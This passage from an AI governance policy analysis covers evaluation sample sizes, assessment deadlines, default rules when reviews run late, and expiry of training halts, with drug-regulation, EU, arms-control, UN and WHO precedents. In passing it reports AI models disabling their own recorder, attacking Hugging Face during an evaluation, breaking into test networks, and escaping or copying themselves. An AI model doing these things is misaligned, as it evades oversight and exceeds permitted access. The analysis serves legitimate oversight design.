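Sample size also limits what assessors can learn, particularly when they want to show that a model is safe. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how many trials without a single failure it takes to make a clean result convincing. The number of trials, *n*, must satisfy

*n* ≥ ln *τ* / ln[(1−*q*)/(1−*rq*)]

Here *q* is the failure rate of a dangerous model and *rq* is that of an acceptable one. The clean result must reduce the odds that the model is dangerous to a fraction *τ* of their starting value. Kaur assumes that an acceptable model fails half as often as a dangerous one (*r* = 0.5) and that the two are equally likely at the start. She also assumes that missing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The odds then have to fall to 1 to 100, so *τ* is 0.01.

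| Failure rate of a dangerous model | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,097 |

The runs in Anthropic's incidents took between about 10 and 34 hours each. If a trial takes a day and assessors can run 100 at once, 915 trials take a little over nine days and 92,097 take two and a half years. With enough computing power to run 10,000 trials at once, the 92,097 trials would also take about nine days. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack.

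Assessors would still have to read the results. METR's computing credits at OpenAI came to about $300 per transcript, and at that price 92,097 transcripts would cost about $28 million. METR's transcripts were unusually long and it searched them repeatedly, so simpler trials should cost much less.

The formula also assumes that trials are nearly independent. Testers often write many versions of one task, and a model that passes one version will probably pass the others. In Kaur's example, with ten versions of each task and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, assessors need 1.9 times as many trials, or about 1,740 instead of 915.

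Other assumptions can lower the number of clean trials needed. In the earlier example, the chance of danger was 34% after two warning signs, and a missed danger was about ten times as bad as a year-long halt. With those values and a failure rate of 1 in 100, the formula gives about 320 clean trials.

If an acceptable model fails once in 200 trials, as assumed, it has only about a 1% chance of completing 915 without a failure, so a panel that insisted on a clean result would reject nearly every acceptable model. The panel should instead decide in advance how many failures to allow. An acceptable model would average between four and five in 915 trials, and a dangerous one about nine. If the behaviour is so serious that an acceptable model must never do it, 459 clean trials give the same reduction in the odds.

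Assessors can usually confirm a danger with fewer trials than they need to rule it out. The model in the invented case switched off its recorder in 4 of 300 tasks. If that was close to its true rate, assessors would have a 95% chance of seeing it happen again in about 225 repeat trials.

Testing for an ability can take even fewer attempts, because one genuine success is enough to show it. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that AISI gave a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview ten attempts at each of two simulated networks. The model broke into one network six times and the other three times. A model that succeeds in 30% of attempts has about a 3% chance of failing all ten.

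Better tests also reduce the number of trials needed. Kaur describes a team of experts who adapt their methods as they go and would draw out the harmful behaviour from 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If three such campaigns all failed to draw it out, the odds that the model is dangerous would fall by a factor of 729, a larger drop than 9,000 ordinary trials would give at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Each campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, and must start without using anything from the others.

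The 90% is only an illustration. To measure the real figure, assessors need a positive control, a reference model that they know has the dangerous ability. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the ability. A figure measured this way will still be too high for a model that hides its ability.

### Deadlines for three kinds of case

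These examples allow a rough calculation for three cases. In the easy case, a suitable test already exists and the behaviour is common enough to reproduce in a few hundred short trials. In the middling case, the incident is large, its records are scattered, and the fault takes about 915 day-long trials to check. In the hard case, assessors have no working test, the behaviour is very rare, or the panel needs to know how training produced it.

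| Step | Documented example | Easy | Middling | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining access | 17 days to nearly complete data (METR at OpenAI) | 1 | 7 | 14 |
| Preparing tests | 60 days to set up a benchmark (US order, below) | 1 | 3 | 28 |
| Drawing out full ability | 41 hours for one browser attack (Astra) | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Repeated runs | 10 to 34 hours each (Anthropic) | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| Human comparison | Tasks of up to a day (Transformer) | 0 | 2 | 7 |
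| Analysis | Six days on site (METR at OpenAI) | 2 | 6 | 14 |
| Developer's reply | About ten days in four rounds (METR at OpenAI) | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Decision | None | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Total days** | | **10** | **38** | **97** |

The last three columns are estimates, which assume that the agreement requires the developer to give access and that the panel decides before anyone prepares a public version of the findings. The hard case allows two weeks for several expert campaigns run in parallel, because tens of thousands of ordinary trials could take far longer.

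METR's 28 days at OpenAI and the 25 days between OpenAI's two findings on Astra are both shorter than the middle estimate. But METR didn't have to test a halted model, and OpenAI didn't have to ask anyone for access to its own model. The 97 days for the hard case may be too few, and some hard cases will end without an answer no matter how long the assessment takes.

A pause for a longer assessment also needs stronger early evidence to justify it. With the illustrative values used earlier, a 10-day pause is better than doing nothing if the chance of danger is above 1.4%. That threshold rises to 2.2% for a 38-day pause and 3.8% for a 97-day pause, still well below the 9.4% for a year-long halt. The thresholds would be higher if longer assessments were also less accurate, as they may well be in hard cases.

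### The 30-day window in the American order

The United States has a review window of similar length, though for a different purpose. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for "up to 30 days" before releasing them to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

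The order covers models with advanced hacking abilities. It gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmarking process, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Taking part is voluntary, and the order rules out using the scheme to create a licensing requirement. The scheme therefore gives the government time to examine a model but no power to delay its release or stop its training.

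The length of the window seems to reflect bargaining more than any estimate of how long tests take. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) says industry representatives had argued that 90 days would slow product releases. The Internet Governance Project (2026), which is sceptical of AI pauses, says supporters of market-led development welcomed the cut. It also worries about national security agencies reviewing models before release at all.

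Thirty days is still reasonable for the order's own purpose. If the tests and human results are ready and the developer has volunteered access, the middling case loses three steps and takes 26 days. It would be too short for most middling cases that began with an unexpected incident, and far too short for hard ones. The original 90 days would have covered nearly all of the hard case. (So would the upper end of Amodei's proposed 60-to-90-day waiting period.)

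The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also warns that the review may be too short to identify some risks. Outsiders will find this difficult to check because, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), the administration does not plan to publish the detailed framework that companies agreed to in August. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the Congressional Research Service, those didn't provide for public transparency either, so outsiders can learn little from them about how long the institute's tests take.

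A secret test is harder to game, but a treaty could not rely on a fully secret one, because one government would have to accept a halt based on a test that only its rival had seen. Both sides would need to approve the method and scoring rule in advance, even if inspectors kept the individual questions secret.

### Staged deadlines

A panel often can't tell at the start whether a case is easy or hard. If it sets every deadline to suit hard cases, a developer with a faulty log file could lose three months of training. Staged deadlines at about days 10, 40 and 100 would avoid this.

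By day 10, the assessors should have tried to reproduce the behaviour and checked that the original records are genuine. The panel could then confirm the halt, lift it, or narrow it to a partial restriction. To continue without confirming, it should have to name the question that remains open and the test that would answer it. "We need more time" would not be enough. At day 40 it should need stronger evidence than it had at the start, and an extension should be available only for a test that the assessors can finish by day 100. (A later section discusses what happens if the panel misses a deadline.)

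This would end many false alarms early, but a stage can also end too soon. At day 10, the data METR had from OpenAI was far from complete, and Anthropic's first review missed an incident. The panel should be careful about lifting a halt on day 10 just because a search found nothing more. It would have much better grounds for doing so if the assessors had repeated the original task many times without a failure, or had found an innocent cause and shown that removing it stops the behaviour.

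The agreement also has to specify when the clock starts. If it starts when the halt is ordered, a developer can use up the time by delivering data slowly. If it starts when the assessors have all the data they want, a hostile assessor can prolong the halt by asking for more. One solution is to agree in advance on a fixed list of data. The clock would start when the halt is ordered and pause only while something on the list was missing.

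### Preparing before an alert

Much of this work could be done before anything goes wrong. Governments and developers could agree on who may enter a developer's premises, what they may copy, and how to protect trade secrets. Developers could also keep better records. OpenAI's transcripts had no timestamps for individual actions, so METR had to reconstruct the order of events from clues such as an agent checking the clock.

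Regular testing during training would help too, because assessors would know what was normal for the model. METR worked this way when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had already judged that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to pose certain risks, so it could focus on whether the newer model had changed in ways that mattered. But this kind of baseline goes out of date quickly. The Mythos Preview version that broke into both of AISI's networks came only a month after the model's launch, and no earlier model had completed the harder network.

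Preparation helps least in the hard case. Standing access would save up to 14 of its 97 days, but assessors would still have to build a test for something nobody expected. Anthropic routinely ran hacking evaluations before releasing its models, but it had never tried an exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the internet was real and had no permitted solution. That combination exposed the problem in Mythos 5.

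## What happens when the deadline passes without a decision

Even well-prepared assessors will miss some deadlines, so an agreement has to state in advance whether training resumes when they do. This default will affect how people behave before the deadline, because anyone who likes it can get it by making the review late.

### Four defaults and who gains from delay

| Default outcome | What happens to the run | Who gains if the review is late |
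|---|---|---|
| Lapse | Training resumes | The developer |
| Continuation | The run stays stopped until someone decides | Rivals, and reviewers who would rather not decide |
| Automatic confirmation | The run stays stopped until the developer meets the exit terms | Rivals, and reviewers who can't prove the danger |
| Referral | The run stays stopped for one short extension while a higher body decides | Whichever side expects to win there |

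If the pause ends automatically at the deadline, a developer can resume training by withholding logs until the assessors have no time to read them. The withholding need not be obvious. If the data arrived as slowly as OpenAI's data reached METR, a 30-day deadline would leave assessors only 13 days with the full set.

If the pause continues, the developer has a strong reason to cooperate, but reviewers have little reason to hurry. An official who lifts a halt too early may have to answer for a disaster, while few people will blame one who takes another month. A state whose own developers are behind gains from every extra week, and its experts on the panel can prolong the pause by asking for more tests.

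Confirming a preliminary finding automatically benefits the same people even more. It also defeats the purpose of having two standards of evidence, since the finding would become a confirmed one without anyone proving it. The developer would then have to repair a fault that might not exist.

Under referral, the case goes to a higher body, such as a council of member governments, which has perhaps four weeks to decide. Stalling the assessors achieves less, because it only moves the decision to that body. But the agreement still needs a final default in case that body can't decide either.

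### Silence from a drug regulator

American rules on drug trials use two of these defaults at different stages. A company that wants to test a new drug on people applies to the FDA. According to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, the company can begin the trial 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency orders a clinical hold, which delays or suspends trials.

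Once the FDA has ordered a hold, however, the company can't proceed until the agency tells it that the hold is over. After the company fixes the problem and asks for the hold to be lifted, the FDA has 30 days to reply in writing, counted from when the company has given a complete response to the problems the agency listed. The hold stays in place even if the FDA misses that deadline. If the FDA proposes to terminate an application and the company doesn't answer within 30 days, the application ends.

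This arrangement seems sensible because it lets research proceed when the regulator is slow, unless someone has found a problem. A provisional halt is more like the hold than the original application, because a panel orders it only after finding specific evidence. The drug rules therefore give some support to keeping the halt in place after the deadline.

The FDA's rules also show how a continuing halt can become permanent. If every trial under an application stays on hold for a year, the FDA can make the application inactive, and after five years of inactivity it can move to terminate the application. To revive an inactive application, a company files a new plan, and here too it can start 30 days later if the FDA doesn't respond.

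The FDA can let a trial go ahead when the deadline passes without a decision because it can stop the trial at any time, even by telephone. Some commenters on its rules wanted a hold to take effect only after the company had spoken to the reviewer or, in cases that didn't threaten participants, after it had used up its appeals. The FDA replied that its procedures had to suit a system that gives reviewers little time to decide.

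### OpenAI's proposal for late evaluations

A recent proposal for American AI law would also treat a late review as permission, but would give the reviewer no power to stop a model later. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) asks Congress to require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block the release. Under the deadline rule, which would not affect training, developers could "deploy without penalty" if CAISI missed a legal deadline because of staffing, hardware or other constraints.

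In a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) argues that automatic permission "inverts the usual precautionary logic". The rule would constrain developers least when CAISI was busiest. She suggests funding CAISI to match its workload or replacing the automatic permission with a time-limited extension. A draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, and she expects the cost of hiring experts to limit CAISI more than computing power will.

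OpenAI can partly answer Khan's criticism. It would make evaluations compulsory only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, and without some deadline an underfunded agency could hold up every release. A missed deadline would also change less than Khan suggests, because a developer could release its model even after a bad evaluation. The public would mainly lose the findings, which the developer would otherwise have to disclose along with its response.

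More seriously, the phrase "other constraints" could include a lack of access, so a developer that handed over its model late might still be free to release it on time. Khan's extension would solve this only if its length depended on how long the developer had kept CAISI waiting. If Congress wants a missed deadline to count as permission, as it does for drug trials, it should give someone the power to stop a release afterwards. Khan notes that Anthropic's rival plan would do this by letting the government reverse deployments that fail its tests.

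### Silence as agreement in the EU

Under *Article 79* of the EU's AI Act, a national authority that restricts a risky AI product must notify the European Commission and the other member states. They have three months to object, or 30 days if the product breaks the Act's prohibitions on certain uses of AI. If nobody objects, the measure automatically counts as justified, though the company keeps its procedural rights.

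This supports automatic confirmation less than it appears to, because by the time other governments can object, the national authority has already evaluated the product, found that it breaks the law and given the company up to 15 working days to act. A provisional halt confirmed by silence would rest only on a suspicion, because nobody would yet have made such a finding.

An objection sends the dispute to the Commission. Under the European Commission's *Article 81*, the Commission has six months from the original notification to decide, or 60 days for prohibited practices. A government that objects on the last day of a three-month period therefore leaves it only three months. The article specifies no outcome if the Commission is late. The country must withdraw its measure only if the Commission finds it unjustified, so the restriction presumably stays in place there. The procedure applies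 from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 81*, so there is little experience of how missed deadlines are handled. A treaty should specify the outcome, since two rival governments would probably interpret the gap in opposite ways.

### If a third of reviews run late

An example shows how much the choice of default matters. Suppose a third of reviews miss a four-week deadline. Three-quarters of the late reviews finish four weeks later, and the rest never reach an answer.

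This example uses the same illustrative costs and test accuracy as the earlier threshold formula, and assumes that a dangerous run has a 5% chance of doing its harm in any four weeks of training. A confirmed halt again lasts 52 weeks, including the pause. If the pause lapses, the assessors keep testing while the run trains. If the case goes to a higher body, the assessors get four more weeks. If the case is still unresolved then, the higher body decides it on incomplete evidence and is right 70% of the time.

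Under the lapse default, for example, a dangerous run causes an average loss of 72.5 if the assessors finish late and 500 if they never finish:

0.75 × 72.5 + 0.25 × 500 = 179.4

The last two columns below include the two-thirds of reviews that finish on time. They are calculated on the assumption that 20% or 34% of paused runs are dangerous.

| Default | Late review, safe run | Late review, dangerous run | All reviews, 20% dangerous | All reviews, 34% dangerous |
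|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lapse | 7.6 | 179.4 | 25.3 | 37.2 |
| Continuation | 22.3 | 37.5 | 19.8 | 24.4 |
| Automatic confirmation | 52.0 | 0 | 25.2 | 26.6 |
| Referral | 14.6 | 75.0 | 20.3 | 26.9 |

Lapse is the worst default in both cases, mainly because some reviews never finish. Continuation is the best, though only narrowly at 20%. Below about 17%, referral is better than continuation because it leaves fewer safe runs stopped for a year. If the higher body is right 80% of the time instead of 70%, referral is better up to about 26%.

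These figures assume that nobody delays a review on purpose. If developers could prevent every late review from finishing, the average loss under lapse would rise to 45.8 at 20% and 72.8 at 34%. The actual loss would probably be higher still, because developers would also make more reviews late, and those with something to hide would try hardest.

Continuation has a similar weakness. If rivals or reluctant officials could keep every late review from finishing, it would do exactly as badly as automatic confirmation. They have less reason to stall under referral, because the case moves elsewhere after four weeks. If referral prevented stalling, it would be clearly better than a stalled continuation at 20%, and about equal at 34%. The choice between continuation and referral therefore depends largely on whether the drafters trust the reviewers.

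### Stopping the clock

A developer gains much less by withholding records if the deadline moves back one day for each day it withholds them. Suppose assessors working to a 30-day deadline ask for logs on day 2 and receive them on day 20. With a fixed deadline, they have 10 days left. If the deadline moves back by the 18 days they waited, it falls on day 48 and they have 28 days left. The training run stays paused during the extension, so the developer's delay prolongs its own halt.

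Assessors could abuse this rule to gain time, just as a drug regulator could keep calling a company's response incomplete. The agreed list of data suggested earlier would prevent most of these disputes, but assessors will sometimes need a record that nobody thought to list. An independent referee could decide within two days whether they need it, and the clock would keep running until the referee agreed.

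If a government refuses access but offers a reasonable alternative, the countdown to the deadline should continue. If it offers no alternative, the countdown should pause, but only until a fixed date. After that date, the panel should have to use the separate obstruction ground described earlier.

Requiring reasons for an extension is a weaker remedy, since an official who wants one can always find a reason to give, but it is still useful because the higher body then has a claim to check. The FDA must explain a hold in writing within 30 days and give its reasons if it later refuses to lift the hold. The EU goes further and requires the national authority to report the company's arguments as well as its own. A treaty should copy the EU rule, because otherwise governments on the council might hear the developer's case only from the developer's own government, which they may not trust.

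### Different defaults for different dangers

Under the FDA's rules, what happens when the agency misses its deadline depends on how dangerous the trial is. Most trials can start if the agency hasn't replied after 30 days. But trials that enrol people without their informed consent can't start without written authorisation, according to a copy of the rule published by CustomsMobile. The agency is supposed to answer those within 30 days too. The stricter default makes sense because people enrolled without consent can't protect themselves by declining to take part.

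An AI agreement could make a similar distinction. If the model has escaped from a test environment or tried to copy itself, more training could do harm quickly, and the pause should continue until someone decides. If the worry is that the finished model could help the public make weapons, and the developer has secured it well, stopping training is less urgent than stopping release, so the halt to training could lapse while a ban on release continued. Most other cases could go to the higher body.

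By this reasoning, OpenAI's default of automatic permission is hard to defend, because it would apply at release, when a dangerous model first reaches large numbers of people. It is especially hard to defend for models with public weights, because a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but can't recall weights that people have downloaded.

The treaty should assign each trigger a default in advance, and the panel should record in its preliminary finding which default applies. If governments could argue about this at the deadline, each would describe the danger in whatever way produced the outcome it wanted.

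### Who has to win the vote

In an international body, the side that wants something other than the default has to find the votes. The larger the majority needed, the smaller the group that can block a decision and let the default take effect.

The Chemical Weapons Convention makes challenge inspections hard to stop by letting them go ahead by default. Under *Article IX*, any member state can demand one of these short-notice visits to a site in another member state. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of all members of the treaty's Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. They can do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope, and neither the state requesting the inspection nor the state to be inspected can vote.

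The Council has 41 members, so 31 would have to vote to stop an inspection. If the accuser and the accused both sit on the Council, any nine of the other 39 can let the inspection proceed by abstaining. The Council can keep discussing the case, but this can't delay the inspectors. Afterwards, it reviews whether the accuser abused the procedure.

States have been very reluctant to request these inspections, so the voting rule is largely untested. Inspections also ordinarily last no more than 84 hours, and governments might accept a rule that makes such a short visit nearly unstoppable but reject the same rule for a month-long halt.

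The UN Security Council has tested a similar default. In 2015 it unanimously adopted Resolution 2231, endorsing a deal that gave Iran relief from UN sanctions in return for limits on its nuclear programme. United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) describes the resolution's "snap-back" procedure for restoring the sanctions if Iran broke the deal. Once a participant reported a serious breach, sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to continue the relief.

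France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the process of restoring UN sanctions on Iran in August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution to continue sanctions relief received four of the nine votes it needed (Mishra, 2025). Nine members voted against it and two abstained. A week later, Russia and China failed to win a six-month delay (Massoud, 2025, *UN Security Council blocks bid to delay Iran 'snapback' sanctions*). The UN Secretariat then treated the sanctions as back in force from 27 September.

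The same votes could have produced the opposite result under a different default. If the Council had needed a resolution to restore sanctions, the nine opponents of relief would have had just enough votes, but Russia or China could have vetoed it. Because the Council instead needed a resolution to continue the relief, Russia and China had to find nine votes, and Britain, France or the United States could still have vetoed it.

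Under another part of the same arrangement, inaction by the Council favoured Iran. When the commission overseeing the deal sent the Council a recommendation on a proposed nuclear-related sale to Iran, the recommendation counted as approved unless the Council adopted a resolution rejecting it within five working days. The UN Security Council (2016) also asked any member that wanted such a vote to explain why.

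Suppose an AI agreement has a 15-member council that needs 12 votes to decide anything. Any four members could then block a decision, which would keep a training run stopped if the pause continues by default, or let it resume if the pause lapses by default. In a dispute between the United States and China, each could probably find three allies, so the default would nearly always take effect. If a simple majority of eight were enough, the default would matter mainly when members abstained or were absent.

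The rule used for Iran would also give one state too much power. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* reports the British representative's view that a single participant's notification was enough to start the process. Britain could then have vetoed the only resolution that would stop the process. Governments accepted this for another country's nuclear programme, but the United States and China are unlikely to accept it for their own AI developers.

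A more acceptable rule would extend the pause once automatically, then require a simple majority of the council to continue it. The first extension has to be automatic because a vote to extend can fail just as easily as a vote to decide, as Russia and China found. As with chemical weapons inspections, neither the developer's government nor the state that raised the alarm would vote. For the most urgent dangers, the council would instead need a majority to lift the pause.

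Even a clear default may not prevent a dispute over whether it has taken effect. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*, the permanent members were still arguing in June 2026 over whether the sanctions on Iran were in force. The Secretariat had restored the sanctions list, but Russia and China held that nobody had validly triggered the snapback. The United States complained that two members were blocking a report from the committee that oversees the sanctions.

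A government could likewise claim that a pause's clock never properly started or had already run out, and let its developer resume training. The chemical weapons treaty reduces this risk by having the organisation's Director-General check immediately that each inspection request meets the formal requirements. An AI agreement could have a similar official certify when a pause begins, when its clock stops and when it ends. A government could still ignore the certificate, but would find it harder to present a breach as an honest disagreement about dates.

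## Expiry dates and renewal in international health emergencies

Once a panel has confirmed a halt, the agreement needs a way to end it. Without an end date, the halt continues until somebody agrees that the repairs worked, even if the developer has already repaired the fault. Under a sunset rule, the halt ends on a set date unless those who want it to continue win a renewal by then.

The best-developed international example is the International Health Regulations, a binding agreement among 196 states on controlling the spread of disease. Under the regulations, the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" and issue temporary recommendations, such as vaccinating travellers before they leave an affected country. The recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them.

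### From an outbreak to a recommendation

WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains the current rules. A government must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event on its territory that may be an international emergency. WHO can also follow up reports from other sources, but it must ask the government to verify them before acting. The government then has 24 hours to send an initial reply.

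If the Director-General thinks there is an emergency, the Director-General consults the affected state about this "preliminary determination" (Article 12). If the two agree, the Director-General asks an emergency committee what to recommend. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether there is an emergency.

The Director-General picks the committee from a roster of experts and should include at least one nominated by the affected state. That state can present its views, but it can't have the meeting postponed to do so. The committee advises, and the Director-General makes the final decision.

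Article 12 lists the evidence for the Director-General to consider: the state's own information, a standard decision chart, the committee's advice, the available science, and an assessment of the risks to health, of international spread and of disruption to traffic. It sets no standard of proof. An emergency is an extraordinary event that poses a public health risk to other states and may need a coordinated response. "Risk" here means only a likelihood of something that may harm people's health, so the Director-General can act well before the facts are settled. When choosing recommendations, the Director-General has to consider whether a less restrictive measure would protect people equally well.

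Under Article 15, each extension can last up to three months, and the Director-General can end the recommendations at any time. The affected state can propose ending them and argue its case before the committee. Even with extensions, temporary recommendations may not continue beyond the second World Health Assembly (the annual meeting of WHO's member states) after the declaration.

However, only the recommendations expire. The declaration of an emergency lasts until the Director-General decides that the event no longer meets the definition, so it is still in force when the committee considers each renewal. An AI agreement should set an expiry date for the finding of danger as well as for the order to stop training. If the finding remained in force, renewing the order would be close to a formality.

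### The amendments of September 2025

Amendments to the Regulations took effect on 19 September 2025 for 182 of the 196 states, according to WHO's *Statement of the Forty-Third Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2025). They created a higher category, the "pandemic emergency". It applies to a communicable disease that needs a faster and broader international response and that is spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and disrupting societies, or is at high risk of doing so.

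*Standing Recommendations under the International Health Regulations (2005)* (Nannini and Burci, 2024) reports that the United States and others proposed intermediate alerts, because critics thought a choice between emergency and no emergency was unrealistic. The amendments to the Regulations instead added a level above the existing emergency and none below it, so they don't give WHO a milder formal response to weaker evidence.

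Two smaller changes are more relevant to a training halt. The Director-General must now send governments the evidence behind the recommendations and the names of the committee's members, along with the committee's views. If a government refuses WHO's help in assessing an outbreak and the risk is serious enough, the rules now say that WHO "should" share what it knows with other states, where they previously said "may". The three-month expiry did not change.

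### Four emergencies

| Emergency | Declared | Ended | Committee meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polio | 5 May 2014 | Extended again in August 2026 | 45 by May 2026 |
| COVID-19 | 30 January 2020 | May 2023 | 15 |
| Mpox (first emergency) | July 2022 | May 2023 | 5 |
| Ebola in the Democratic Republic of Congo | 17 May 2026 | Maintained in November 2026 | Second in August, another in November |

The Ebola emergency is the closest of the four to a provisional halt, because the Director-General acted on early evidence. Congo declared the outbreak on 15 May 2026, and the Director-General declared an international emergency two days later, partly because nobody knew how large the epidemic was. At that point the affected province had eight laboratory-confirmed cases and 246 suspected ones, according to dpa-AFX's *Ebola Outbreak In Central Africa Declared International Emergency*.

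The committee had not yet met. Article 12 seems to allow the Director-General to declare an emergency before the committee meets if the affected states agree, since the Director-General then has to ask the committee only about the recommendations. But the same article lists the committee's advice among the things to consider before deciding, so the text is less clear than it should be. An AI agreement should say explicitly whether one official can start a halt before the panel meets.

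The early alarm was justified. *WHO chief says Ebola outbreak in DR Congo remains 'public health emergency'* (Bir and Taştan Sevinç, 2026) reported more than 5,000 confirmed cases and 2,325 deaths by the committee's second meeting, on 18 August. Daily Sabah's *DRC's Ebola crisis deepens as WHO maintains international emergency* put the totals in November at more than 11,300 infections and 5,500 deaths, with 400 to 500 new infections a week. The Director-General kept the emergency in place both times.

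The reviews also gave WHO a chance to revise its advice. Uganda had found no new cases since 16 July, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), while the epidemic in Congo was still growing fast. WHO's recommendations of 24 August varied with the risk each group of states faced. Another update on 27 November called for better security and faster research (WHO, 2026). A panel renewing a training halt could likewise use the review to let the parts of the work that no longer look dangerous resume.

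The COVID-19 and mpox emergencies both ended while the diseases continued. The COVID-19 emergency began on 30 January 2020 (WHO, 2020) and lasted more than three years. Nannini and Burci explain that the temporary recommendations for both diseases stayed in place for three months after the emergencies ended. The Director-General then replaced them with standing recommendations, which are meant for continuing risks and which WHO had never used before.

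A separate review committee must advise on standing recommendations before WHO issues them, and WHO must submit them to the Assembly for consideration. The Regulations set no time limit on them, but the Director-General gave both sets an end date, 20 August 2024 for mpox and 30 April 2025 for COVID-19. After ending an emergency, WHO can declare another when the danger returns. It declared a second mpox emergency in August 2024 and ended it in September 2025.

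### Twelve years of three-month measures

A measure with an expiry date can still last for years, as the polio emergency shows. WHO's Director-General declared the emergency on 5 May 2014 and asked for a reassessment every three months, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency Status*. The emergency committee held its 45th meeting on 14 May 2026, according to WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fifth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). After another unanimous review, the Director-General extended the recommendations for three more months from 21 August, according to Daily Pakistan's *Pakistan faces WHO's Fresh Travel Restrictions over Polio Threat* (2026).

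That makes about 45 renewals in a row. If each review had been independent, with a 90% chance of renewal, the recommendations would have lasted two and a half years on average, and the chance of 45 successive renewals would have been under 1%. For a 50% chance of 45 renewals, each one would have to be about 98.5% certain. Polio remained a danger, so some of that certainty was justified. But treaty drafters can't count each review as an independent chance to end a halt if the same people are looking at similar evidence.

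In December 2023 the committee acknowledged concerns about how long the emergency had lasted and suggested exploring standing recommendations. It repeated the concerns in March 2024, according to *Public health round-up*, and unanimously advised another extension. More than two years later, WHO was still extending the temporary recommendations.

By August 2026 Afghanistan and Pakistan had recorded only four cases of wild polio that year, though 57 environmental samples in Pakistan had tested positive. The virus was still crossing the border between the two countries, and vaccinators could not reach about 250,000 children in one region of Pakistan. These are good reasons to keep vaccinating, but it is less clear that a danger in its thirteenth year is still an "extraordinary event", particularly when the Regulations have a separate procedure for continuing risks.

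The committee also warned that falling case numbers did not prove that vaccination campaigns were good enough to eradicate the disease. That concern is reasonable, but eradication is a stricter test than the definition of an emergency, which does not mention it. A panel on AI could likewise confirm a halt because a model had attacked an outside computer, then refuse to end it until the developer had shown that the model was safe in every respect. At each renewal, the panel should have to ask whether the original danger condition is still met.

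The outer limit in Article 15, the second World Health Assembly after an emergency is declared, did not end the polio measures either. That Assembly met in May 2015, and its resolution *Poliomyelitis* (2015) recalled the emergency and its temporary recommendations. States were still reporting on how they were carrying out the recommendations in February 2016, according to WHO's *Statement on the 8th IHR Emergency Committee meeting* (2016). The COVID-19 recommendations also outlasted their second Assembly, by two years. The limit would never apply if each renewal created new recommendations, as WHO could argue.

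A final deadline is hard to enforce if officials think obeying it would be dangerous. Drafters can make enforcement easier by deciding in advance what will replace the measure. They also need to name someone outside the panel who can declare that the measure has ended.

The meeting dates also suggest that the recommendations have sometimes lapsed. The eighth and 45th meetings were 123 months apart, but 37 renewals of three months each cover only 111 months. Unless the Director-General also renewed the recommendations between meetings, the gaps must add up to about a year. A short gap may do little harm in public health, because governments can keep vaccinating travellers. But if a halt to AI training lapsed for a week because an official signed a document late, the developer could legally restart the run.

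### Reasons and compliance

Published reasons make weak renewals easier to spot, if they appear in time. The polio committee met on 14 January 2026, but its statement came out on 4 March, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *30 Countries At-Risk For Poliovirus Transmission* (2026). That seven-week delay was more than half the length of a renewal. After a similar delay, a developer would have little time left to challenge a three-month halt.

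The Regulations also require only a "brief summary report" of each meeting, not an explanation of how the event meets each part of the definition. The amended rule on sharing evidence should help outsiders check a decision, but a committee can still support its conclusion with a long list of concerns that don't quite match the definition. An AI panel should have to address each part of the danger condition separately and publish any dissenting opinions. The Regulations already give members of WHO's review committees a right to record dissent, though the rules for emergency committees do not mention such a right.

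It is harder to say whether the recommendations change what governments do. They are not legally binding, and Nannini and Burci note that the Regulations provide no way to monitor whether states follow the recommendations. WHO's annual reports give combined figures and don't show which countries took up temporary recommendations.

*Modeling the costs and benefits of temporary recommendations for poliovirus exporting countries* has the best figures on the polio case. Between May 2014 and the end of 2016, the committee's recommendations covered five countries where wild polio was spreading. Only Pakistan, Afghanistan and Cameroon gave WHO evidence of substantial implementation. Cases exported from the five countries caused no known new outbreaks, whereas imported polio had regularly caused outbreaks in the previous decade. The recommendations may have helped, but the study also points to lower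 overall infection and better immunity in polio-free countries.

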